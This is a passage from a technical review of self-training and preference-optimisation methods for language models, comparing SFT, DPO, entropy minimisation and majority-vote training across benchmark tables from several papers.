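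They turned this into a gain by having the same model check the answers first. It reconstructed the question from each solution and compared it with the real one, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the solution was correct. In the main set-up the model wrote eight solutions per question and repeated every check five times. A solution entered the training data only if it passed every time. The table shows the average change on two held-out benchmarks in each field. (The abstract reports figures twice as high for the 4B model because it adds the two benchmarks together.)

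| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

Some of these tests are so small that the 4B model's 10-point rise on AIME 2026 corresponds to three problems. Still, 17 of the 18 scores rose. The other, the smallest model's score on a very hard science test, fell by 0.9 points.

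The quality of the checking mattered. When Lee and Liang replaced the three checks with a single question about correctness, asked just as many times, the 4B model's gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. Strict checking also requires enough candidate solutions per question, because with only a few, too little training data remained.

The same model writes and judges, so no outside information enters this process. This fits the sharpening theory of Huang and colleagues, in which training stores the result of a search that takes a lot of compute. Lee and Liang's comparison supports that reading. The 4B model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on another contest when it ran the whole procedure at test time, with up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained model scored 69.3% and 46.0% with one call per problem.

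The sampling settings may partly explain why unfiltered code answers hurt here and helped at Apple. In the example fork above, temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95 give target probabilities of 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16. This mildly sharpens the model's distribution, whereas the Apple settings for Qwen would have flattened it. But Llama improved at temperature 0.8, and the two teams used different versions of Qwen3-4B, different problems and different training recipes. Trying both sampling settings on one model would be an easy test.

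### Filtering by correctness

Filtering a model's outputs against known correct answers adds information the model lacks. STaR (2022) is the classic example, and it repeats the filtering and training over several rounds.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-round version of this filter with other ways of training on the same questions. Each score below is an average over eight mathematics and programming benchmarks, with eight samples per question.

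| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| SFT on its own first attempts, each followed by a correct revision | 57.6 | 50.3 |

Both models learned more from their own correct solutions than from those of DeepSeek-R1. Unlike SFT on greedy answers, He et al.'s method sampled solutions at temperature 0.7 and kept only the correct ones. They report no run on unfiltered samples, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from filtering.

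The last row is relevant to what a rejected answer can add. Each example contains the model's first attempt, a sentence implying whether it was right, and the revision. Training on 6,000 of these examples beat training on 15,000 correct solutions. He et al. credit the failed attempts, which an ordinary filter throws away. But the trained models also wrote much longer answers, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the difference.

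Self-training can also shorten a model's answers without lowering its accuracy if the filter selects for length as well as correctness. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on its own answers, keeping only those that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and sampled new answers from the current model at every step. The average answer fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

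The sampling temperature mattered even with this filter. At 0.3 or 0.6 instead of 1.0, answers became far too short and accuracy dropped or collapsed, likely because each round sharpened the model's distribution further. If a model fitted its samples exactly each time, ten rounds at temperature 0.6 would be equivalent to one round at $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.006, which is practically greedy decoding.

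### Majority votes

Agreement among a model's samples can substitute for known answers. *Semantic Voting* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Jiaxin Huang and others, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, which used the majority answer to decide which of a model's solutions to train on. (A different group developed the sharpening theory.) One successor, ScPO, builds preference pairs from the most and least popular answers and trains with DPO. Another, TTRL, rewards each sample for matching the majority. All three methods need answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

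The majority vote can differ from the greedy answer, so training on it can correct errors that SFT on greedy answers could not. Whether this helps overall depends on how the wrong votes are spread across prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that majority labels can replace verified ones when wrong votes are rare and specific to single prompts, because their effects on shared parameters then average out. If a misconception affects many prompts, its effects point in the same direction and do not cancel. Even in the favourable case, training on verified answers produced a better final model, and majority voting mainly made single samples more reliable.

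Gains from voting also tend to level off or reverse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a small Qwen model trained with majority votes at first matched or beat the same model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. With the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), the accuracy of the majority vote under TTRL improved early and then levelled off, whereas a variant that also preserved variety among the samples kept improving.

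### Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation comes closest to what SFT on greedy answers does, because it makes a model more certain without checking whether its answers are correct. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three forms of it. The first resembles SFT, in that the model writes answers and is then trained to lower the entropy of its next-token distribution at each position. The second is reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. The third adjusts the logits during decoding without changing the parameters. The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the second method did as well as or better than one trained with standard reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples.

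The SFT-like form of entropy minimisation changes the logits by different amounts than greedy SFT does. For a token with probability $p_v$ in a distribution with entropy $H$, one step of size 1 changes the logit by $p_v(\log p_v + H)$. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the changes are +0.17, −0.05 and −0.12, compared with +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 for a greedy target. The difference is greatest at a near-tie. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a greedy target raises the first logit by 0.49, while entropy minimisation raises it by only 0.01. Entropy minimisation therefore leaves near-ties almost unchanged at first, although repeated steps would eventually make one token dominate there too.

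Part of the reported gains comes from models learning to follow format instructions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which used confidence as the only reward, reports improvements in mathematics and science across model families. The largest were in models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow the instructions. Models that already followed them well also improved, so format does not explain all of the gains.

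*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports large gains from training on a single unlabelled example. A later version gives the training length as about ten steps, far fewer than the 195 in one pass of SFT on the greedy Llama answers. Memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation for the gains, because the paper pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data with test material removed. If mild sharpening helps and more of it does harm, some of the disagreement between these experiments could be due to when training stopped.

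Scoring is another likely cause. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, the same small Qwen model was trained on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with low entropy as the reward. Its greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already gave, right or wrong, which can change a sampled score a lot without changing the greedy score.

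## Experiments that give both methods the same answers

In most of the successful self-training experiments, developers filtered the answers or sampled them in a special way, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training method. A fairer test is to train one model twice from the same starting point, once with SFT on a set of chosen answers and once with preference training on the same answers paired with rejected ones. Preference training usually does better than SFT in this comparison, but not always.

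### UltraFeedback-Weak

For their pilot study, Geng and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which many models answered the same prompts and GPT-4 scored the answers. They removed every answer by a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left 14 models, the highest-rated being Vicuna-33B at 1,091. The two Llama models they trained were rated higher, at 1,103 (3B) and 1,176 (8B). For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring remaining answer as the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. They call the resulting dataset UltraFeedback-Weak.

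| Benchmark | 8B, SFT on chosen | 8B, DPO on pairs | 3B, SFT on chosen | 3B, DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −6.1 | +0.2 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| MATH | −8.4 | +0.9 | −5.3 | +2.6 |
| GSM8K | −5.8 | +0.2 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | −16.0 | +1.4 | −6.4 | +3.7 |
| IFEval | −18.3 | +2.9 | −8.5 | −0.3 |
| BigBench-Hard | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | −6.0 | +1.1 | −4.1 | +3.0 |
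| HumanEval+ | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| **Average** | 63.9 → 56.1 | 63.9 → 64.5 | 57.8 → 54.0 | 57.8 → 59.0 |

SFT lowered all 16 scores. More than half of the 8B model's total drop came from the two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, while its programming and general reasoning scores barely changed. The model seems to have picked up the older models' habits while keeping most of its abilities.

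The loss on HumanEval+ was small, whereas SFT on the 8B model's own greedy answers lowered its score there by 3.6 points. This fits the idea that greedy SFT lowers pass@10 by making programs more alike, since answers from 14 different models are more varied than one model's greedy answers. However, the two trained models differ by fewer than five problems.

The DPO gains are about as large as the benchmark noise for the 8B model and somewhat larger than the noise for the 3B model. BigBench-Hard scores fell in both runs, as they did when the 8B model was trained to prefer its own answers to its sibling model's.

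GPT-4, a much stronger model than either Llama, labeled the weak answers in this dataset by comparing them prompt by prompt, so the pilot study can't show that a model improves without strong supervision. The later experiment with the two Llamas matters partly because its labels came only from model size.

### Varying the quality of the chosen answers

A larger comparison by Geng and colleagues shows where SFT starts to help. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that the *Tulu 3* team had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences, and trained it by SFT on answers from six Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For DPO, they used each model's answers as the chosen ones, paired them with answers from every smaller Qwen model, and reported the best result for each chosen model.

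SFT helped only when the Qwen model that wrote the answers was better than the model being trained, and it helped more the better the Qwen model was. DPO helped with all six sources, although the 1.5B model's answers gave the smallest gain. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

The comparison somewhat favours DPO. For the 72B model's answers, there were six possible sets of rejected answers to choose from for DPO, but only one dataset for SFT. The starting model had also already been through SFT on strong answers, and Geng and colleagues note that this may have left less for further SFT to add. But neither point explains why DPO improved the model using the same chosen answers that made it worse under SFT.

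### Weak answers to mathematics problems

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the reasoning model Nemotron-8B and problems from the public OpenR1-Math collection. One dataset paired answers from s1-7B with answers from the smaller s1-3B, without checking whether either was right. The other used only answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, with correct answers as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected.

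Nemotron-8B averages 71.1% over seven mathematics tests, far ahead of s1-7B at 51.4% and s1-3B at 34.7%. One epoch of SFT on the s1-7B answers made Nemotron-8B worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 answers made it better. DPO improved it by similar amounts with either dataset. Lee and colleagues show these training results only in a chart, so the exact gains are unclear.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, up to Nemotron-49B. Scores in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, barely changed, while scores in science and programming kept rising. A wider quality gap between chosen and rejected answers may therefore help most on tasks where the model still has a lot to learn, which is also how they explain the flat mathematics scores.

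To find out what the gap consists of, they had GPT-OSS-120B rate each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy, arithmetic and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). The average gap in step coherence was 0.96 points between s1-7B and s1-3B, and 2.08 between Nemotron-49B and s1-3B. When s1-32B wrote the chosen answers, training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps did about as well as training on all 16,500. Step coherence was the most reliable quality to select by. But they report no run on 5,000 random pairs, so any 5,000 pairs may have been enough.

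### The model's own answers, with labels from an answer key

In those experiments, other models wrote the chosen answers. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had the trained model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, write almost all the chosen answers and all the rejected ones. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions to each training problem at temperature 0.8 and compared the final answers with the answer key. They formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution over an incorrect one. (They added the human-written solution to the correct ones, so that every GSM8K problem had at least one.)

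They also tried a third loss, which adds SFT on the chosen answer to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

with $\alpha = 1$. The table shows accuracy after one round of training. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
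| SFT on the chosen answers | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on two of the three benchmarks and gained nothing on MATH, so training on pairs doesn't always improve a model more than training on the chosen answers alone. This doesn't contradict the delta learning hypothesis, because the answer key made these chosen answers better than the model's average, and SFT on better answers should help.

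The combined loss did best on all three. It beat SFT by 7.9 points on GSM8K, far more than noise could explain, but by only 0.9 points on MATH. Doubling the data added less than two points to either method on GSM8K. Three more rounds with newly sampled answers raised the GSM8K score to 78.0, then 81.1, then 81.6.

Pang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the training answers to see why. SFT on the correct solutions raised the probability of the incorrect ones almost as much, which is unsurprising because the same model wrote both for the same problem and they probably share a lot of text. Plain DPO widened the gap between correct and incorrect solutions, but on GSM8K the correct ones became less probable. Only the combined loss made the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.

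A fall in the chosen answer's probability isn't always harmful, but it may explain some failures of DPO. In the Qwen comparison by Geng and colleagues, 2 of the 21 pairings made the trained model worse. Both used the 72B model's answers as the chosen ones, with rejected answers from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. In both runs, training lowered the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. All three Qwen models were much stronger than the model being trained, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model learned to avoid good answers.

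### The model's own answers, with labels from the model

Only some tasks have an answer key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers instead. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became the chosen and rejected answers in a preference pair. They trained the model with DPO on about 4,000 such pairs, then used the new model to produce the pairs for a second round.

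| Measure | Before DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

Yuan and colleagues also tried adding only good answers to the training data, which did not help, whereas preference pairs did. This result is the closest to Geng and colleagues' because no answer key or stronger model picked the chosen answers.

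The win rates may overstate the improvement, since the model's answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind test, so length bias in the AI judge can't explain all of the gain. But the training did not improve arithmetic, and Yuan and colleagues think it mainly helped the model use what it already knew better.

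The labels also contained some outside information. Yuan and colleagues kept a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. Training on these examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% before any DPO.

### Newer ways to label a model's own answers

Both papers used Llama 2 models, which are now old. Later work has mostly changed how the pairs are labeled. When a model grades itself, its answers improve but its grading may not. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a successor, Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgments and trains on the results. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

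Judging steps also avoids penalising correct steps that come before a mistake. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that rejecting a whole solution penalises all of its steps, even if only the last one is wrong. DPO cancels this penalty only where the chosen solution contains the same steps. *GPO* (2025) avoids the problem by generating both continuations from the same unfinished solution. It then prefers the continuation with the higher advantage, an estimate of how much a step improves the expected result. This method scored 86.8 on MATH and 88.5 on GSM8K, compared with 82.4 and 86.1 for ordinary DPO.

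In *SGPO*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) create the quality gap by having the model revise its own answer using a good reference answer. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision to the original. On AlpacaEval 2, this beat ordinary DPO by up to 16.0 points for a 7B Qwen model and 6.3 for an 8B Llama. The model wrote both answers, but it had learned to revise from examples by GPT-4 Turbo, so some of the training signal came from a stronger model.

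At the other extreme, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which the only reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer, so the labels contain no outside information. Such training repeats sharpening over several rounds and has the same limits.

### Pushing towards right answers and away from wrong ones

Training on a preference pair pushes the model towards one answer and away from another. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested these two effects separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, drawing eight fresh samples per problem at each step, and a checker marked each sample right or wrong. One run used only the right samples, so it was close to SFT on the model's own correct answers. Another used only the wrong samples and lowered their probability.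 A third used both but gave the right samples a tenth of the weight.

Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@256.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100.0 |
| Right samples only | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100.0 |
| Both, right samples at weight 0.1 | 76.6, 96.7 | 10.6, 56.7 | 62.0, 97.5 |

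A model that was never trained towards correct answers improved at pass@1 about as much as one trained only on correct answers. The first model also kept its pass@256, while the second model's pass@256 fell on all three tests. On MATH, the second model already did worse than the untrained model at four samples per problem.

The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained with its reasoning mode switched off. Training on only the wrong samples raised its MATH score to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it gets with the mode on, while training on only the right samples brought no improvement.

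The mathematics makes this result more surprising than it looks. Let $s$ be the chance that a sample is right, $g_+$ the average gradient of the log-probability over right samples, and $g_-$ the average over wrong ones. Over all of a model's own samples the gradient averages to zero, so

$$s\,g_+ + (1-s)\,g_- = 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad -g_- = \frac{s}{1-s}\,g_+$$

For any one problem, pushing away from the wrong samples moves the model in the same direction, on average, as pushing towards the right ones. In the objectives that Zhu, Xia and colleagues define, the loss is $-s$ for right samples and $1-s$ for wrong ones, averaged over problems. These losses differ only by a constant, so with unlimited samples the two runs would have the same gradient, in both direction and size, at every step.

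The difference must therefore come from having few samples, or from details of the optimiser. Suppose tokens A and B are both right, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and C is wrong, with probability 0.2. If the model samples A, one positive step of size 1 lowers B from 0.30 to 0.18, although B is right. If it samples C, one negative step of the same size lowers C to 0.07 and raises both A and B. Zhu, Xia and colleagues explain the difference in this way, saying that negative steps spread probability over the remaining candidates in proportion to the probability the model already gives them.

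Problems that the model always solves probably matter as well. The run on wrong samples makes no update on them, while the run on right samples keeps training on the model's own unfiltered answers. The average update from those answers is zero, but sampling noise remains and nothing corrects it, so the model can drift towards whichever correct answers happened to be sampled.

A similar mechanism could explain why Llama's HumanEval+ score fell after SFT on its own answers but not after DPO. The evidence is indirect, because Zhu, Xia and colleagues used fresh samples and a checker, while the Llama pairs were fixed, greedily decoded and unchecked.

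Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of only pushing the model away from wrong samples. The run that kept a small push towards right samples avoided this decline. Similarly, Pang and colleagues found that DPO worked best with an SFT term. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which they describe as unusually good at reasoning to begin with, and a model that starts out weaker might gain less.

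Which wrong answers the model learns to avoid also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers. It therefore trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. This fits the logistic regression analysis, in which the best source of rejected answers has the same faults as the student.

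### When the reversed pairs also help

One of Lee and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on the assumption so far that the labels cause the improvement. They trained Nemotron-8B on preference pairs with each of the four combinations of right and wrong solutions, and every combination raised its mathematics score from about 71.1%. Preferring right solutions over wrong ones did best, at 73.0%, and preferring one wrong solution over another did worst, at 71.9%. Preferring wrong over right came in between, so the model improved even when the labels favoured the wrong solution every time. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, reversing the pairs lowered the average by 0.7 points.

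The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the labels could have mattered equally in both experiments. The earlier calculation for the two Llamas put the general effect of DPO, $g$, at about −0.1 points and the effect of the labels, $d$, at about 0.6. For Nemotron, preferring right answers over wrong ones gained 1.9 points and the reverse gained between 0.8 and 1.9, which puts $g$ between 1.4 and 1.9 and $d$ between 0 and 0.6. The experiments differ in the general effect, which was near zero for Llama and large for Nemotron.

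Lee and colleagues explain their result by the quality of the reasoning. This explanation works only if the chosen solutions were better reasoned on average. When both solutions are right or both are wrong, the final answer can't determine which one is chosen, and Lee and colleagues describe no other rule for choosing. If they chose at random, the labels contain no information about reasoning, and the first update averages to zero.

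It's also hard to see how preferring right answers over wrong ones and preferring wrong answers over right ones could both improve a model's reasoning. On average, the first updates in the two cases are exact opposites, so if one improves the model, the other should at first make it worse. A gain from both has to come from later in training, from noise, or from how the researchers picked the final model.

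The last of these is a real possibility. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from just before the loss levelled off. If they judged performance on the same benchmarks they report, this would lift all four results above the starting score, even if training did nothing on average. Noise from sampling answers at temperature 0.7 could add to this effect. If resampling moved each of the seven tests by one or two points, the difference between two averages would typically move by 0.5 to 1.1 points, while the four gains range from 0.8 to 1.9 points.

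The Llama control is not firm evidence either. Its drop of 0.7 points is only 1.3 times the likely benchmark error, although the gap of 1.1 points between the two directions is about twice that error. The bold-section experiment is still the clearest case of the labels causing the change, but it measured formatting.

A gain of a point or two after DPO is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from the quality gap, unless training with reversed or random labels fails to produce the same gain. UltraFeedback-Weak, the s1 pairs, and the pairs of Pang and colleagues all lack such a control. However, training on the Pang pairs with the combined loss raised the GSM8K score by 17.5 points, far more than a general effect of the size seen in Nemotron could explain. For the Nemotron pairs, the most useful next experiment would be to assign the labels at random, train again with several seeds,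 and choose the checkpoint on separate problems.

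## Full training pipelines and replications

Geng and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score by 0.4 points using 50,000 pairs, but Meta had already trained that model on preferences. Developers more often apply DPO right after SFT, with several times as many pairs. In that setting, pairs labelled only by model size have produced gains of five or six points, though one replication found almost no gain.

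### The Tulu 3 test

The *Tulu 3* team collected answers to about 271,000 prompts from strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and had GPT-4o score them. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had been through SFT only, on the resulting preference pairs. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but replaced the answers. In their best version, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen answer and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote every rejected one. Skipping the scoring saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees, and generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

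The table shows five of the eleven benchmarks and the average of all eleven. DROP is a reading test.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 14.1 | 45.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| + Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 62.0 | **63.4** |
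| + Llama 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| + Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| + original *Tulu 3* pairs | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 62.5 | **63.0** |

The 6.2-point gain is about ten times the likely benchmark noise, but the 0.4-point lead over the original data is well within that noise. Both teams kept the best of several seeds, which inflates both scores a little.

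Calling the 3B model's answers "weak" can be misleading. The 3B model's average is almost the same as that of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model in training, only because it scores low on DROP and a few other tests. It beats Tülu-3-8B-SFT on seven of the eleven benchmarks and scores twice as high on MATH, so some of the improvement in mathematics could come from chosen answers that were better than the trained model's own.

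The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models give cleaner evidence. Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct is 11.4 points worse on average than the model being trained, and nearly 10 points worse on GSM8K. Yet training that model to prefer the 1.5B model's answers over the 0.5B model's raised its average by 2.1 points and its GSM8K score by 3.8. About two-fifths of the total gain came from MATH, where the 1.5B model is better than the model being trained. Without MATH, the average still rises by about 1.3 points.

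AlpacaEval 2 accounts for about a third of the gain from the best pairs. The model's win rate tripled to 36.1%, twice that of the model whose answers it learned to prefer. Without this benchmark, the average gain falls to 4.4 points, which is still large.

The result also held with another starting model and another loss. With OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another Ai2 model whose post-training was SFT only, the average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's own judged preference data. SimPO, which uses no reference model, raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT by 5.2 points.

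### How wide a gap is enough

Geng and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, and the results also show how much better the chosen answers have to be. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each of the seven models on a scale of 1 to 5, and the quality gap between two models was the difference between their average ratings.

Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on that scale, then levelled off. The original *Tulu 3* pairs fit the same curve, although their chosen answers averaged 4.44, compared with 3.98 for those from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Pairs whose chosen answers came from the 1.5B model helped less than their gap would predict. Geng and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak compared with the one being trained.

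Geng and colleagues ran no controls with equal or reversed pairs on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so a general effect of DPO could in principle explain any single gain. The sweep partly makes up for this. All 21 runs used the same 100,000 prompts and the same loss function, yet the results ranged from a drop to a gain of several points, so the difference must have come from the answers. Quality may not be the only cause, since models of very different sizes also tend to write in different styles.

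A separate test suggests that the size-based labels were good enough. GPT-4o agreed with them on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. If the disagreements were random mistakes in the size-based labels, the expected first update would be 61% as large as with perfect labels (0.805 − 0.195 = 0.61), but in the same direction.

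### When the chosen answer also becomes less probable

In the two Qwen pairings that made the model worse, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, the chosen answers became less probable along with the rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*.

The DPO loss allows the chosen token's probability to fall. If every token had its own independent logit, a training step would still always raise that probability. But a real model computes its logits from shared internal features, so a step can lower it.

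In a three-token example, A has probability 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2, and A is chosen over B. The model computes each logit as the inner product of an internal vector with the token's fixed vector, which is (2, 1) for A, (2, 0) for B and (0, 3) for C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the update moves the internal vector in the direction (0, 1). Each unit of movement raises A's logit by one and leaves B's unchanged, but it raises C's by three because C has three times as much of that feature as A. After a step of size 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.41 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.44 for C. The loss has fallen because A is now 2.7 times as likely as B, up from 1.7 times, but A has become less probable, and the most probable token is now C, which appeared in neither answer.

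Whether this does harm depends on what C is. If both answers in a pair are poor, moving away from both may improve the model. If both are better than anything the model would normally write, the probability has to move to worse answers, as may have happened with the 72B pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, because pairs that preferred the 32B model's answers to the 14B model's did no such damage, even though those answers were also close in quality and much better than the trained model's. Adding an SFT term, as Pang and colleagues did, can keep the chosen answers from losing probability.

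### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* describes a model released in late 2025 and trained partly with delta learning. Its Think versions write out long reasoning before they answer. After SFT on more than two million examples, the team tried further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3-32B, one of the few strong models whose reasoning was openly available, and this made the model worse. They then ran DPO with Qwen3-32B's answers as the chosen ones and answers from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. They removed unsuitable chosen answers but did not filter the rejected ones, because they thought a mistake there may provide a useful contrast.

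The table compares the models after SFT and after DPO on up to 200,000 pairs. PopQA tests recall of facts, and IFBench tests instruction following, like IFEval, but is harder.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 90.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 75.6 |
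| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 | 30.7 |
| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 88.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 30.0 → 28.3 | 37.0 → 34.4 | 37.3 |
| **Average of 17 scores (calculated)** | 62.2 → 64.3 | 69.7 → 71.7 | 74.8 |

DPO raised 11 of the 17 scores for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one. It lowered both instruction-following scores for both models, whereas IFEval rose most in the Llama experiment. Subsequent reinforcement learning more than made up for those losses. The team also reports that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after SFT.

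These results support only half of the delta learning hypothesis, that pairs can improve a model when SFT on the chosen answers makes it worse. The chosen answers weren't weak, since Qwen3-32B beats even the 32B Olmo model after SFT on 15 of the 17 scores. The team takes the harm from SFT on a stronger model's answers as a sign that the model had already learned about as much as it could from imitation. Learning another model's way of writing may also have hurt it more than the remaining gains could help.

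For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, the developers combined the same kind of pairs with others that a GPT judge had selected from many models. They say the two kinds of data gave complementary gains.

### A replication that found almost no gain

Curci and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly. They began with the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, a 1-billion-parameter Ai2 model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts and regenerated the answers with one larger and one smaller model at a time. They tried five pairs: Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo2 32B over 1B, OLMo2 7B over 1B, and Gemma2 27B over 9B.

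The original judged data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average, and the best of them raised it by 0.67. The formula for benchmark noise gives the four-benchmark average a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the judged data's gain is well beyond noise, while none of the single-pair results differs clearly from zero.

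They also trained six chat models on seven benchmarks. The last two columns of the table show the results of mixing answers from more models, still without a judge.

| Trained model | Judged, many models | One pair (average) | Seven models mixed | Nine models mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | | |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
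| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
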